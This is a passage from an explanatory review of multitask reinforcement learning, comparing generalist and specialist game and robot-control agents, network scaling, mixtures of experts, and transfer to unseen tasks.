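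The specialists trained on up to 100 million samples each, and the generalists on up to 400 million samples spread over several games. The comparison between them counts only the generalist's samples from the game in question. Saved versions of the agents then played one another and received Elo ratings based on their wins and losses, as chess players do.

One generalist learned three games with all the simulation's features, including trade and professions. It earned higher ratings than the specialists in Survival and Team Battle, even when trained on fewer samples from those games. In the third game, which assigns agents a wide range of objectives, the generalist and specialist completed a similar share of them. A second generalist learned five simpler games. It beat the specialists in four, despite training on fewer samples from those games, and roughly matched them in the fifth, Sandwich,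 in which teams fight each other and growing numbers of computer-controlled enemies. Its lead was largest in the harder games, such as Protect the King.

The second generalist needed less computing time than its five specialists combined. It took about 16 hours on a desktop computer, compared with about 20 hours for the specialists, and used 400 million samples rather than their total of 500 million.

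Elo ratings measure how well agents play relative to one another, not in absolute terms. In the game with assigned objectives, even the best agent completed fewer than 16% of them. The games also share much, including their observations and basic rules, and Choe and colleagues acknowledge that they are more alike than independent games would be. Still, the researchers were surprised that the approach worked at all with so few games, because they had expected to need a separate policy for each.

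### SIMA: more games or more of the same game?

The best-known result in favour of breadth comes from Google DeepMind's SIMA, an agent that follows short written instructions in 3D games. It sees the screen as a human player would and acts through the keyboard and mouse. Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues trained it by behaviour cloning on recordings of people playing (*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, 2024). They tested it on 1,485 tasks in seven environments, including both commercial games and environments built for research. Most tasks, such as turning left, collecting wood or opening a menu, take less than about ten seconds.

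For each environment, the researchers also trained a specialist on that environment's recordings alone. All the agents had 1.2 million training steps except the Goat Simulator 3 specialist. The researchers had little data for that game and worried that the specialist would overfit, so they tested it every 200,000 steps and kept the best version, from step 400,000.

The generalist performed 67% better than the specialists on average, and significantly better in every environment. This is a relative gain, so if a specialist succeeded 20% of the time, the generalist would succeed about 33% of the time. In a separate test on No Man's Sky, a space exploration game, SIMA succeeded in 34% of attempts and expert human players in 60%.

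The generalist and the specialists trained for the same number of steps but on different amounts of data. The generalist learned from recordings of all its environments, while each specialist went over a much smaller set more often. The generalist therefore spent less of its training on any one game than that game's specialist did, but still played it better, because what it learned from the other games more than made up for the difference.

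This is strong evidence that breadth helps when recordings of each game are limited, but much weaker evidence about what would happen with plenty of data. An agent that learns by reinforcement can keep practising, as the TD-MPC2 specialists did, but SIMA's specialists could learn only from what people had recorded. A fairer test of specialisation would give each specialist as many hours of recordings of its own game as the generalist had across all games.

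Abi Raad and colleagues also trained agents on all but one environment and tested each agent on the one left out. These agents averaged roughly 90% of the specialists' performance, according to a chart in Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024). An agent given no instructions scored a little above 30%, so most of this performance depended on understanding language.

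The agents did well at skills common to many games, such as walking down a hill or picking up an object of a certain colour. The specialists were weaker at these skills but better at actions specific to their own game. The 90% figure averages over both kinds of task, so the agents could score close to the specialists without having learned most of what a specialist knows.

Some of the environments were not entirely new to the agents either. All the agents used pretrained vision networks that the researchers had tuned on images from several of the environments, sometimes including the one left out of an agent's training. Those images did not include any from Goat Simulator 3, yet the agent that had never trained on that game still did about as well as the specialist. But the specialist had unusually little data, which made it easier to match. In WorldLab, a research environment where the agents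 did especially well, many of the test tasks were general ones, and the software had much in common with the other research environments. The researchers also trained each comparison agent only once, so the results for single environments are less certain than the average.

### What tips the balance

The amount of data per task explains much of the disagreement between these studies, though it probably matters relative to the difficulty of the task. Breadth helped most in SIMA, where the specialists had a fixed and limited supply of data. Newt did best against specialists when each had practised for only 100,000 steps. Meta MMO's generalist kept its lead even after tens of millions of samples per game, but those games are hard, and the low completion rates suggest that even 100 million samples left the specialists with much to learn.

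The contrast between picking up household objects and the more varied LIBERO tasks suggests that similar tasks favour the generalist. But the ten-object experiment shows that similarity is not enough. Two grasping tasks can require nearly the same movement but different finger positions, and a shared network has to learn exactly where they differ. Specialists have the advantage when the shared network is too small to represent those differences. That advantage should shrink as the network grows, provided the training method can use the extra capacity.

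Whether joint training or specialists come out ahead can depend on how the training budget is counted. A user who needs only one of Newt's tasks should count total steps, which favours a specialist, since most specialists converged in under 5 million steps, a twentieth of Newt's total. For a user who needs all 200 tasks, the relevant comparison is at 100 million steps, where the specialists still do better. Choe and colleagues counted only samples from the target game, which is reasonable if the other games are worth learning anyway. Counting gradient steps favours the joint run in Korniak and colleagues' 16-task comparison. If Newt's budget includes the steps needed to obtain its demonstrations, it rises from 100 million to about 1.1 billion, more than the specialists used to reach 0.80.

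## Do larger or partly separate networks remove the cost?

Newt had only 100,000 parameters per task, so it may have done worse than its specialists just because its network was too small. If so, a larger network should close the gap. Newt and LDM-v0 improved with size only up to a point, but they may still have lacked capacity, because an agent can fail to use all the parameters it has.

### Why larger value networks did worse

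In supervised learning, a larger network usually fits the data better, but researchers long found the opposite with value functions, even for agents with a single task. This is probably because a larger network fits the errors in its own training targets more closely, and so passes more of them on to the next targets.

In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) enlarged a transformer that estimated values for simulated robot tasks. In one test, this reduced the success rate from 46% to 6%. Transformers use attention to weigh their inputs, and in the larger versions nearly all the attention went to a few inputs. With an added loss term that kept attention spread out, the largest version did up to 43% better than the smallest.

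Simpler networks can fail through runaway value estimates. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) reports a test on a simulated two-legged walker in which an automatic check flagged signs of this problem in 17 of 32 runs with large value networks. The check flagged no runs with layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer. But in the 15 pairs where neither run was flagged, the normalised networks had a median return of 85, against 252 for the others. Normalisation therefore made the networks more stable but did not improve their returns, at least early in training. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that neither a better architecture nor a better training regime was enough by itself.

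### BRC: several remedies at once

Nauman, Cygan and colleagues combined several remedies in an agent named after its paper, *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, or BRC for short. For robot control it builds on SAC, with a small policy network and very large value networks. The value networks differ from ordinary ones in four ways:

- **Residual blocks.** Each block computes x + f(x), so it adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Information can pass through the block even while f is still poor.
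- **Regularisation.** Layer normalisation turns activities of (2, 4, 6) and of (200, 400, 600) into the same three numbers, about (−1.2, 0, 1.2), so activity can't grow without limit. A separate penalty keeps the weights small.
- **Classification.** The bins that keep the tasks' gradients balanced are 101 possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. If the network gives 70% to a return of 4.0 and 30% to 4.2, its estimate is 4.06. Reward scaling turns the largest return so far on each task into about 10, so if that return is 500, a reward of 5 becomes 0.1.
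- **Learned task embeddings.** Each task has a vector of 32 numbers, which the network receives along with the observation. Training adjusts these numbers to reduce the value loss, so tasks with similar values can end up with similar vectors. After training on a mixture of robots, tasks with the same body had clustered together.

Nauman and colleagues trained versions with 1 million to 1 billion parameters. On nine humanoid tasks, ordinary value networks got worse as they grew, while BRC's improved. Specialists stopped improving at about 64 million parameters, but the generalist kept improving beyond 250 million. Larger networks also had fewer conflicting gradients.

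To measure how much each change contributed, the researchers tested the larger network, the classification loss and the task embeddings in every combination. Enlarging the network from about 4 million to 256 million parameters accounted for 62% of the total improvement.

### Did the generalist catch up with specialists?

BRC's tests cover 283 tasks, but no single network learned them all. The largest run trained one network on 85 tasks in which a robot hand manipulates objects of different shapes. Other runs covered the 50 Meta-World tasks, 20 tasks for a humanoid with hands, and 26 Atari games.

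In the main control benchmarks, the generalist had as many steps per task as each specialist, between 500,000 and 2 million. Its average score matched or beat single-task BRC's on every benchmark. On the 20 tasks for a humanoid with hands, it needed about half as much data as the best specialists, and reached their final performance with 40 times fewer gradient updates in total.

This result favors breadth much more than Newt's does. BRC had about 13 million parameters per task on those 20 tasks, more than a hundred times as many as Newt. Each BRC specialist had a network as large as the generalist's, so the generalist outperformed them with a twentieth of their combined capacity. But the 20 tasks all use the same body, while Newt learned ten unrelated domains, so comparing the two agents doesn't isolate the effect of size.

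The nine humanoid tasks provide a cleaner test. When Nauman and colleagues gave each task its own output layer, the generalist beat the specialists only above a certain network size, as we would expect if smaller networks lacked capacity. When they used learned task embeddings instead, the generalist beat the specialists at every size, so how an agent represents its tasks can matter as much as the size of its network.

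The researchers also trained the agent on three, six or nine tasks. Scores on the same three tasks rose with each increase, and the largest networks benefited most.

The Atari result is weaker. The generalist averaged 85% of the human level and the specialists 67%, but the specialists scored higher in 15 of the 26 games (or 14, since the published table seems to repeat one of their scores by mistake). Boxing alone accounts for about four fifths of the generalist's lead in the average. The generalist won its bouts by an average of 45 points, while the specialist scored roughly as many points as its opponent.

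Nauman and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know when tasks will help one another. Tasks for the same body usually did, but mixing bodies helped only in some cases. In the others, BRC learned slightly more slowly.

Whether a larger network helps also depends on the training method. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that enlarging networks trained with plain PPO brought little or no benefit on two single-robot tasks, and sometimes hurt performance. In *Distillation for Efficient Multitask Manipulation Policies via Conditional Flow Matching* (2026), a plain multitask policy for 16 manipulation tasks stayed below the average of the single-task experts even when enlarged. A policy trained partly to copy those experts beat their average on up to eight tasks and roughly matched it on 16.

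### What BRC's weights are worth on new tasks

On 15 new Meta-World and humanoid tasks, an agent that started from BRC's trained weights learned faster than one starting from scratch. It also beat a fresh agent given all of BRC's training data, so the weights were more useful than the data alone.

In another test, Nauman and colleagues froze the network and gave the robot hand 29 new objects. They used 300 steps of new experience to choose among the task vectors learned in training. The hand then succeeded more than 90% of the time. However, most of the learned vectors worked for most of the new objects, which suggests that the objects required similar movements. All of these tests used robot bodies seen in training, so they provide little evidence about transfer to a new one.

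### Giving tasks their own experts

A *mixture of experts* adds capacity without making all tasks share it equally. It contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much weight each one gets.

Suppose there are three experts, and for a drawer-opening task the router gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns these scores into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the experts output 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the mixture outputs

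0.67 × 1.0 + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.09 × (−1.0) = 0.70

For a walking task, the scores might be 0, 1 and 4, which give weights of 2%, 5% and 94%. The walking task's gradient for each expert scales with that expert's weight, so learning to walk barely changes the first expert, which the drawer-opening task mostly relies on. A common variant saves computation by running only the few experts with the highest scores.

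The separation works only if the router learns to send different tasks to different experts. Pu and colleagues found less gradient conflict in a mixture than in a single network, and tasks whose routing overlapped less tended to conflict less. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) recommends choosing experts by task instead of separately for each token of experience. Otherwise each expert receives only fragments of an episode and may fail to learn how the task unfolds.

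A mixture of experts also adds parameters, which can improve performance on their own. McLean and colleagues widened a plain network until it had as many parameters as each of several specialised multitask designs, including a mixture of experts. On Meta-World, the plain network matched or beat them all.

### M3DT: from 10 tasks to 160

In *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches at equal size on up to 160 tasks. They started from a decision transformer, which predicts actions from past steps and a desired return, and prompted it with a short recording of the current task. They trained only on recorded data.

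The researchers kept the average difficulty and the mix of tasks about the same as they added tasks. Performance still fell, most steeply over the first 40 tasks. Enlarging the plain transformer helped up to about 20 million parameters, but not meaningfully beyond that. At 160 tasks, the largest version had 118 times as many parameters as the smallest but scored only 10 points higher.

Simply adding experts didn't solve the problem either. When Kong and colleagues trained a mixture of 40 experts all at once, it scored 71.9 on 160 tasks, about the same as a plain transformer of equal size. Gradients conflicted even more within the experts than in the plain network's corresponding layers. Their agent, M3DT, therefore trains in three stages:

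1. A shared transformer with 5 million parameters trains on all the tasks. Training stops after 400,000 steps, around the time gradient conflict reaches its peak.
2. The researchers freeze this shared network and divide the tasks into small groups, either at random or by the similarity of their gradients. Each group trains its own expert, which adds to the shared network's output.
3. They freeze the experts too and train only the router, on all the tasks.

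The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. M3DT and the large transformer are almost equal in size in the 160-task column, but M3DT is smaller in the other two.

| Agent | 10 tasks | 80 tasks | 160 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer, 1.5 million parameters | 82.4 | 65.1 | 61.5 |
| Plain transformer, 173 million parameters | 88.2 | 75.7 | 71.7 |
| M3DT, random groups | 89.1 | 78.9 | 76.7 |
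| M3DT, groups with similar gradients | 89.2 | 80.7 | 78.2 |

M3DT reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it, and the averages understate it on the harder tasks. Half of the 160 tasks are variants of two simple problems: making a four-legged "ant" run in 40 different directions and a two-legged "cheetah" run at 40 different speeds. M3DT scored above 90 on these at every scale. On the other half, from Meta-World and DMControl, its score fell from 84.8 with 10 tasks in training to 65.9 with 160. The large plain transformer scored 53.1 on those tasks, so the experts helped most where the tasks were most varied.

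M3DT also used more computation. Training one expert took about 1.8 hours on one GPU, so 40 experts would take 72 GPU-hours. The other two stages bring the total to about 94 GPU-hours, compared with 21 for the large plain transformer. Longer training might have improved the plain transformer somewhat, though its progress had already slowed after gradient conflict peaked.

### What separate experts give up

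If two tasks need the same knowledge, separate experts have to learn it twice. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, makes this precise for supervised learning. Suppose a shared representation can hold C bits of information about its input, and each of T tasks needs b bits to predict its answer. Then

C ≥ T × b − R

where R measures how much the tasks' answers overlap. Ten unrelated tasks that need 3 bits each require at least 30 bits. If all ten need the same 3 bits, R is 27, and 3 bits are enough. Splitting those ten tasks between two separate experts would double the requirement to 6, because each expert needs its own copy. Khan proves that grouping tasks beats sharing everything exactly when the interference it removes exceeds the overlap it loses.

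M3DT limits this loss by keeping a shared network underneath the experts. But that network stops learning early, and Kong and colleagues think its limited knowledge is one reason adding more than 40 experts brought little benefit. With 40 experts, each expert also handles only four tasks on average, so little interference is left to remove. Random groups of tasks did nearly as well as groups with similar gradients, which suggests that having few tasks per expert mattered more than how the tasks were grouped.

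The router also limited performance. As the number of experts grew, M3DT fell further behind a version where researchers picked the right expert for each task by hand. When M3DT ran only the four highest-scoring experts, performance fell as the total number of experts increased, so it has to run all 40 at every step.

### Can anyone predict how large a network must be?

Developers of language models use scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict how a larger run will perform. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, Google DeepMind, October 2026) tested whether this works for reinforcement learning agents. It used a simple actor-critic algorithm to train a separate agent for each of two games with randomly generated levels, the space shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax.

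The researchers first searched for the best learning rates and batch sizes at small budgets and fitted formulas for how these change with computation. Then, at each of five budgets between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, they trained networks of several sizes. A larger network uses more operations per frame, so it sees fewer frames for the same budget. The best sizes followed a power law:

best network size ∝ computation^0.44 in Starpilot, and computation^0.43 in Craftax

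With ten times the computation, the best network is therefore about 2.7 times as large and trains on about 3.7 times as many frames.

Average game scores are hard to extrapolate because they don't rise smoothly as an agent learns. Zheng and colleagues instead had agents play the same levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated Elo ratings from the results. The ratings rose steadily with computation. An agent with ten times the computation would beat its predecessor on roughly 80% of levels.

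They then tested the formulas on budgets outside the fitted range. At 10 times the largest fitted budget, the predicted network size was 31% too large in Starpilot and 3% too large in Craftax, but both networks performed close to the best one tested. At 100 times, the agents' ratings fell about 80 points short of the predictions in both games, which means that an agent as good as predicted would have beaten the real one on about 61% of levels. The Craftax agent still reached 54.0% of the maximum score, compared with a previous record of 20.6%, though it used 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion.

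The smooth trend did not hold at small budgets in Craftax. A larger network was ahead at 10¹⁴ operations, behind at 3 × 10¹⁴, and ahead again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the entrance to the first dungeon always being open, which lets agents enter without defeating enemies. Agents first learned to fight, then learned to reach the dungeon and largely stopped fighting. Because they replaced one skill with another, they didn't need a larger network, and the smaller one benefited from training on more frames.

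The researchers connect this to *ray interference*, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. Because this interference depends on each game's rules and rewards, they argue against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments.

This makes it hard to forecast how much capacity a generalist needs. The formulas describe what happens when computation grows while the environment stays the same, but adding tasks changes the environment and can create new ways for one skill to displace another. Elo ratings are also relative, so they don't measure how many tasks an agent can perform.

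Kong and colleagues' large plain transformer lost about four points each time the number of tasks doubled, which would put it near 68 points at 320 tasks if the trend continued. But 160 additional running speeds would probably lower the score much less than 160 different video games. Khan's inequality accounts for this difference through the overlap R, which nobody knows how to measure for a large set of control tasks. The inequality also counts bits of information, which don't translate directly into numbers of parameters. Developers can reasonably extrapolate from smaller runs when the set of tasks is fixed, but for a larger set they would have to add some of the new tasks and measure again.

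### What capacity can't replace

A larger network can remove much of the interference between related tasks, provided the value network is stable enough to benefit from the added size. BRC's humanoid results are the best evidence for this. For more varied tasks, separate experts reduce the interference further, but M3DT's score on Meta-World and DMControl still fell by 19 points.

A larger network can't learn from a reward that the agent has never received. M3DT avoided this problem because its recordings already contained successful behaviour. BRC learned the robot-hand tasks from sparse rewards, perhaps because a grip learned on one object worked on others. But in the Atari game Private Eye, where rewards are rare, BRC's generalist scored 100 and its specialist 43, compared with a human score of about 69,600.

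A larger network also still needs data on each task. In Zheng and colleagues' formulas, the best amount of data grows even faster than the best network size. An agent can reduce this need by reusing what its tasks have in common. In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained one world model on many humanoid tasks, reasoning that the laws of physics are the same in all of them. Within 1 million steps, their agent beat strong competitors without an especially large network, and it learned more efficiently as they added tasks. But an agent can't work out from shared physics what a new task rewards, so it still needs some experience of that task or a description of its goal.

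## How well do control agents handle tasks they were not trained on?

A score on "unseen tasks" means little until we know what was new about them. The table gives five kinds of novelty:

| What is new | Example | What the agent may be able to reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | A cup stands ten centimetres further left | The whole skill, if training varied the position |
| Layout | The walls of a maze have moved | The controls and rules, but not a memorised route |
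| Goal | A robot that learned to open a drawer has to close it | Its knowledge of how the drawer moves |
| Rules | A tile now rotates any object that lands on it | The controls and some general expectations |
| Body | A walker has six legs instead of four | The aim, but few of the exact movements |

The rows run roughly from easy to hard, but difficulty also depends on how much a task differs from those in training. For example, closing a familiar drawer may be easier than crossing a maze ten times larger than any in training.

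Results also depend on how much the agent may learn during the test. In a zero-shot test, the agent attempts the new task without training on it. An agent with a memory can improve over repeated attempts while its weights stay fixed, because the network receives the history of its earlier attempts as input. Other tests allow further training on the new task, which changes the weights. These tests measure how much practice the earlier training saves, not whether the agent could already do the task.

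### Newt on 20 new tasks

Hansen and colleagues tested Newt on the 20 tasks held out of training, some of which use new bodies. They had a separate copy of the trained agent practise each task online, without demonstrations, and did the same with an agent that started from scratch. Before practice, Newt averaged 0.192 and the untrained agent 0.013. After 100,000 steps on each task, the averages were 0.868 and 0.480.

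Newt's earlier training saved a lot of practice. But its score of 0.868 on the new tasks is about twice its average on its training tasks, which is suspicious for a test of unfamiliar tasks. Part of the reason is that each copy had only one task to learn. The new tasks also seem easier, since the agent that started from scratch reached 0.480 on them in 100,000 steps, while the specialists on the 200 training tasks averaged 0.38 after the same number of steps each.

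The procedure also produces 20 separate specialists rather than one generalist with 20 more skills, and practising one new task could make an agent worse at the 200 old ones.

### What one word can change

To test how well Newt handles unfamiliar wording, Hansen and colleagues ran it on ten new manipulation tasks, six pushing an object and four picking one up, with 100 attempts at each. They first used the correct instruction, which named an object that had not appeared in Newt's training, and then replaced the name with "cube", which was wrong but familiar.

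| Action | Success with the correct name | Success with "cube" |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| Pick up | 10.5% | 0% |

In the pushing tasks, the robot, the object and the physics were the same under both wordings. Newt had therefore already learned movements that worked about a fifth of the time, but the correct instruction almost never produced them.

This probably happened because Newt had seen only 200 instructions. An agent can do well on its training tasks by treating the instruction vectors as 200 arbitrary labels, without learning that the verb specifies a movement and the noun an object. An unfamiliar noun then produces a vector that the policy was not trained to handle, while using "cube" instead produces one close to a known label.

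The familiar word "cube" made picking less successful. It may have triggered a grip suited to cubes, which fails on an object of another shape, whereas a push often works even if the agent is wrong about the shape.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that language understanding is a bottleneck for generalisation. They suggest training on more tasks and more varied phrasing, and letting the agent read individual words instead of one vector for the whole sentence. But better language understanding would solve only part of the problem. Even with whichever wording worked better for each action, Newt succeeded in only about 17% of attempts, compared with 4% with the correct names.

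### Does MR.Q transfer better?

Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran a similar test on 28 held-out tasks, comparing Newt with MR.Q, the agent that learns predictive representations but doesn't plan. Both had trained for 10 million steps on the other 200 tasks.

| Practice on each new task | MR.Q | Newt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.62 | 0.55 |

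MR.Q finished ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks. Newt's scores here are much lower than in its original test, but that test used different tasks and an agent with ten times as much training.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues attribute MR.Q's lead to representations that transfer better. The zero-shot scores support this, though both are low. The later scores are harder to interpret, because MR.Q may learn any single task faster than Newt even without earlier training. Training both agents from scratch on the same 28 tasks would show how much of the lead comes from transfer.

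BRC's weights also speeded up learning on new tasks, but only for bodies that it had already controlled.

### Adapting through memory

A hundred thousand steps is a lot of practice, whereas people often improve at an unfamiliar game within a few attempts. DeepMind tried to train agents to do the same.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world in which software generates the terrain, objects and games. Goals combine simple relations, such as a purple cube being near a yellow sphere or one player seeing another. Because these relations combine freely, there are far more tasks than an agent could practise, and researchers can easily keep some out of training.

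Most randomly generated tasks teach an agent little because they are too easy or too hard. DeepMind therefore trained its agent on tasks that it could sometimes do well but had not mastered, and the selection changed as the agent improved. The trained agent could then play hand-designed games that had been kept out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent received a description of its goal, so this mainly tested how it handled new goals and layouts.

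AdA, the agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), also has to discover hidden rules. In its version of XLand, two objects that touch may turn into a different object, and the agent may have to find out which pair produces the one it needs. It gets several attempts at the same task. The world resets after each attempt but the agent's memory does not, and training maximises total reward over all attempts.

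A simplified example shows why this teaches an agent to experiment. Suppose one of four pairs of objects produces the goal object, and the agent has ten attempts, with time to try one pair in each. An agent without memory that picks pairs at random succeeds 2.5 times on average. An agent that remembers which pairs failed and repeats the one that works succeeds 8.5 times on average, because it fails an average of 1.5 times before finding the right pair. Over millions of tasks with different hidden rules, training favours weights that carry out this kind of search.

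AdA's weights stayed fixed after training, but it still improved over repeated attempts at new tasks, about as quickly as human players. It explored in the early attempts and used what it had found in the later ones. Larger networks, longer memories and a richer set of training tasks all made it adapt better.

AdA's new tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks and had the same body, controls and kinds of rule. AdA had therefore already learned what kind of information to look for in a new task. A game with a different kind of rule would be a harder test.

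Work on more recent agents has not established how far this approach extends. Kulak's LDM-v0 also remembers earlier episodes and covers much more varied environments than XLand, but Kulak did not test it on new environments. Other researchers have turned to updating the weights during the test.

### Learning the rules of a new game

Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) compared memory with weight updates directly in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* They used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Each game has its own rules, which the player has to work out.

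The researchers used the programs of 20 games to identify 69 recurring rules, such as a key moving the player or a pushed block sliding, and the cells each rule changes. They scored predictions only on those cells because scoring whole frames would reveal little. A model that just copies the previous frame gets 98.8% of the cells right.

WARC, a world model with 35 million parameters, first learns to predict the next frame from recordings of people playing 16 or 17 games. It is then tested on a recording of a game it has never seen. At each turn it predicts the next frame, receives the real one, and takes 20 gradient steps on the turns so far. The human player chooses all the actions, so the test measures only how quickly the model learns the rules.

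The table gives accuracy on the changed cells, averaged over roughly the first 100 times each rule applied:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| WARC | 73.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a language model given the game so far as text | 46.7% |
| WARC without earlier training on other games | 36.8% |
| WARC with a memory instead of weight updates | 23.8% |
| WARC with fixed weights and no added memory | 18.4% |

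Neither earlier training nor weight updates did well alone. Updates weren't enough for other designs either, since DreamerV3's world model reached only 27.1% with the same number of gradient steps. WARC also needed turns on which a rule applied to learn that rule. When those turns were left out, accuracy on the rule stayed close to its level with fixed weights.

Memory worked poorly here but well for AdA, which learned to use it on a vast range of generated tasks. WARC's version trained on at most 17 games, and an agent may need far more variety than that to learn a general method of working out rules. Onoda and colleagues leave open whether pretraining on many more games would make memory effective.

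WARC's learning was also slow and partly tied to the cases it had seen. About one rule in five reached an average accuracy of 70% within ten occurrences, and 62% did so within 100. For moves, accuracy was 96% when WARC had already seen the same move, 90% from a new position and 71% in a new direction. For clicks, accuracy fell from 73% on repeats to 34% on new objects.

WARC also tended to apply new rules too widely. After learning how an object moved, it often predicted that the object would pass through the first wall it reached.

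### More games or more recordings?

In a smaller experiment, Onoda and colleagues gave nine versions of a modified WARC different training on up to 20 games, then let each version adapt using 1,000 turns of play in each of five new games.

The error on changed cells fell from 35.2% to 31.5% as the number of training games rose to eight, then levelled off. The share of frames with any wrong cell, a stricter measure, kept falling up to all 20 games. The second measure can improve without the first if the remaining errors are concentrated in fewer frames, or if the model wrongly changes fewer of the cells that should stay the same.

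Having more than two recordings of each game helped little. With a similar total amount of data, a few recordings of all 20 games usually gave fewer wrong frames than many recordings of fewer games. This suggests that developers should record new games before recording more of the old ones.

This evidence is weak, though. The researchers trained each version only once, so they can't tell how much of a 3.7-point improvement would remain with a different random seed. They tested on only five games and had used those same games to choose the settings for adaptation. The benefit of broader training appeared only after adaptation. Before it, no version predicted more than 3% of frames perfectly.

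### From predicting to playing

To test whether better predictions lead to better play, Onoda and colleagues added WARC to a simple program that explores each game by trying untested actions. WARC ranked those actions by how new their predicted results looked. The program cleared the first level within 1,000 actions in 30% of runs without WARC and 46% with it.

With perfect predictions from the game's own code, the program cleared the first level in 61% of runs, but in four of the 20 games it never cleared a level. It could predict the effect of every action but had no way to work out what the goal was.

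### Do capable agents need a world model?

World models have helped with several of the new tasks in this section, but MR.Q, which does not plan, transferred at least as well as Newt. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, whether or not its designers built one in.

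Zhu notes that researchers use "world model" for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator, and that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean an estimate, with bounded error, of the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, and every state can eventually lead to every other.
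- The agent observes the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random.
- The agent can pursue goals made of up to n steps in sequence, including goals that offer a choice between sequences. On every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then estimate each probability P with an error of at most

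√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose P is 0.7 and the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.1). The error is at most 0.22 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. Even if the agent achieves only half the best possible rate, the error for 101 steps is at most 0.09. An agent that can handle long goals must therefore have accurate knowledge, even if it often fails.

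The proof offers the agent revealing choices. For example, suppose a drawer sticks, so that a pull opens it 70% of the time. The agent presses one of two buttons and then pulls the drawer ten times. It succeeds if it pressed the left button and the drawer opens *at most* r times, or if it pressed the right button and the drawer opens *more than* r times. If r is 6, the right button is better, with a 65% chance of success. If r is 7, the left button is better, with a 62% chance.

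A perfect agent therefore switches buttons between r = 6 and r = 7. An observer who sees only which button it presses can infer that the drawer opens about 70% of the time. More pulls make the estimate more precise, though an imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong point. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents achieved longer goals.

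### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. It doesn't show how the agent's network stores this information or whether the agent uses it to plan. An agent may know little about very rare events, and one that pursues only one-step goals need not have a model of the environment.

Richens and colleagues argue that their result removes a key motivation for model-free agents, since these must also learn a model, and that it favours building in an explicit model. The first claim follows, but the second needs separate evidence. The theorem applies to any sufficiently capable agent, including one trained like MR.Q, so it doesn't show which design learns the model more easily.

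The theorem also has little bearing on today's generalist agents. Newt, for example, learned only one or a few goals in most of its environments, far fewer than the theorem requires.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that act partly at random, provided they achieve more than half the best possible success rate. That limit makes sense because an agent that chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin would succeed half the time without knowing anything about the drawer. For agents that don't act at random, goals that offer a choice between just two sequences are enough to establish the result, so the agent has to be competent at far fewer goals.

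The result also extends to agents that can't observe the full state, provided the goals still refer to that state. Such an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The guarantee fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, because an agent that always sees the same thing could meet all such goals perfectly and know nothing about the underlying world.

The theorem concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and colleagues combine it with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt to show that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals, including knowledge of cause and effect. Suppose, for example, that a warning light and a motor always come on together. An agent can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing whether the light's circuit powers the motor or the motor powers the light. If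 someone then disconnects the light, the agent needs to know which one powers the other to predict whether the motor will still run.

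## Can an agent trained on many games play new ones?

Most of the agents described so far need an engineer to connect them to each new environment. An agent that looks at the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, or a gamepad, needs no special connection and can at least attempt any game that a person can, because developers build games for people who play this way. Screen images are also more consistent across games than the console memory that Newt reads in Atari games. Walls, enemies and menus look roughly alike in many games, and the W key often moves the player forward.

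### One set of controls

*Game-TARS* (2025) presents a ByteDance agent that acts only by moving the mouse some distance, clicking a mouse button, and pressing keys. Earlier agents often used higher-level commands that engineers had to write separately for each game. With the simpler operations, recordings of hundreds of games have the same format and can train one network.

These controls are harder to learn at first. When ByteDance trained agents on fewer than 10 billion tokens, an agent with higher-level actions did better in Minecraft, an open-ended game of mining, building and fighting. But with the simpler controls, ByteDance could add 200 billion tokens from other games, which raised the agent's success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%. Adding general image-and-text data and recordings of other computer work raised it to 72%.

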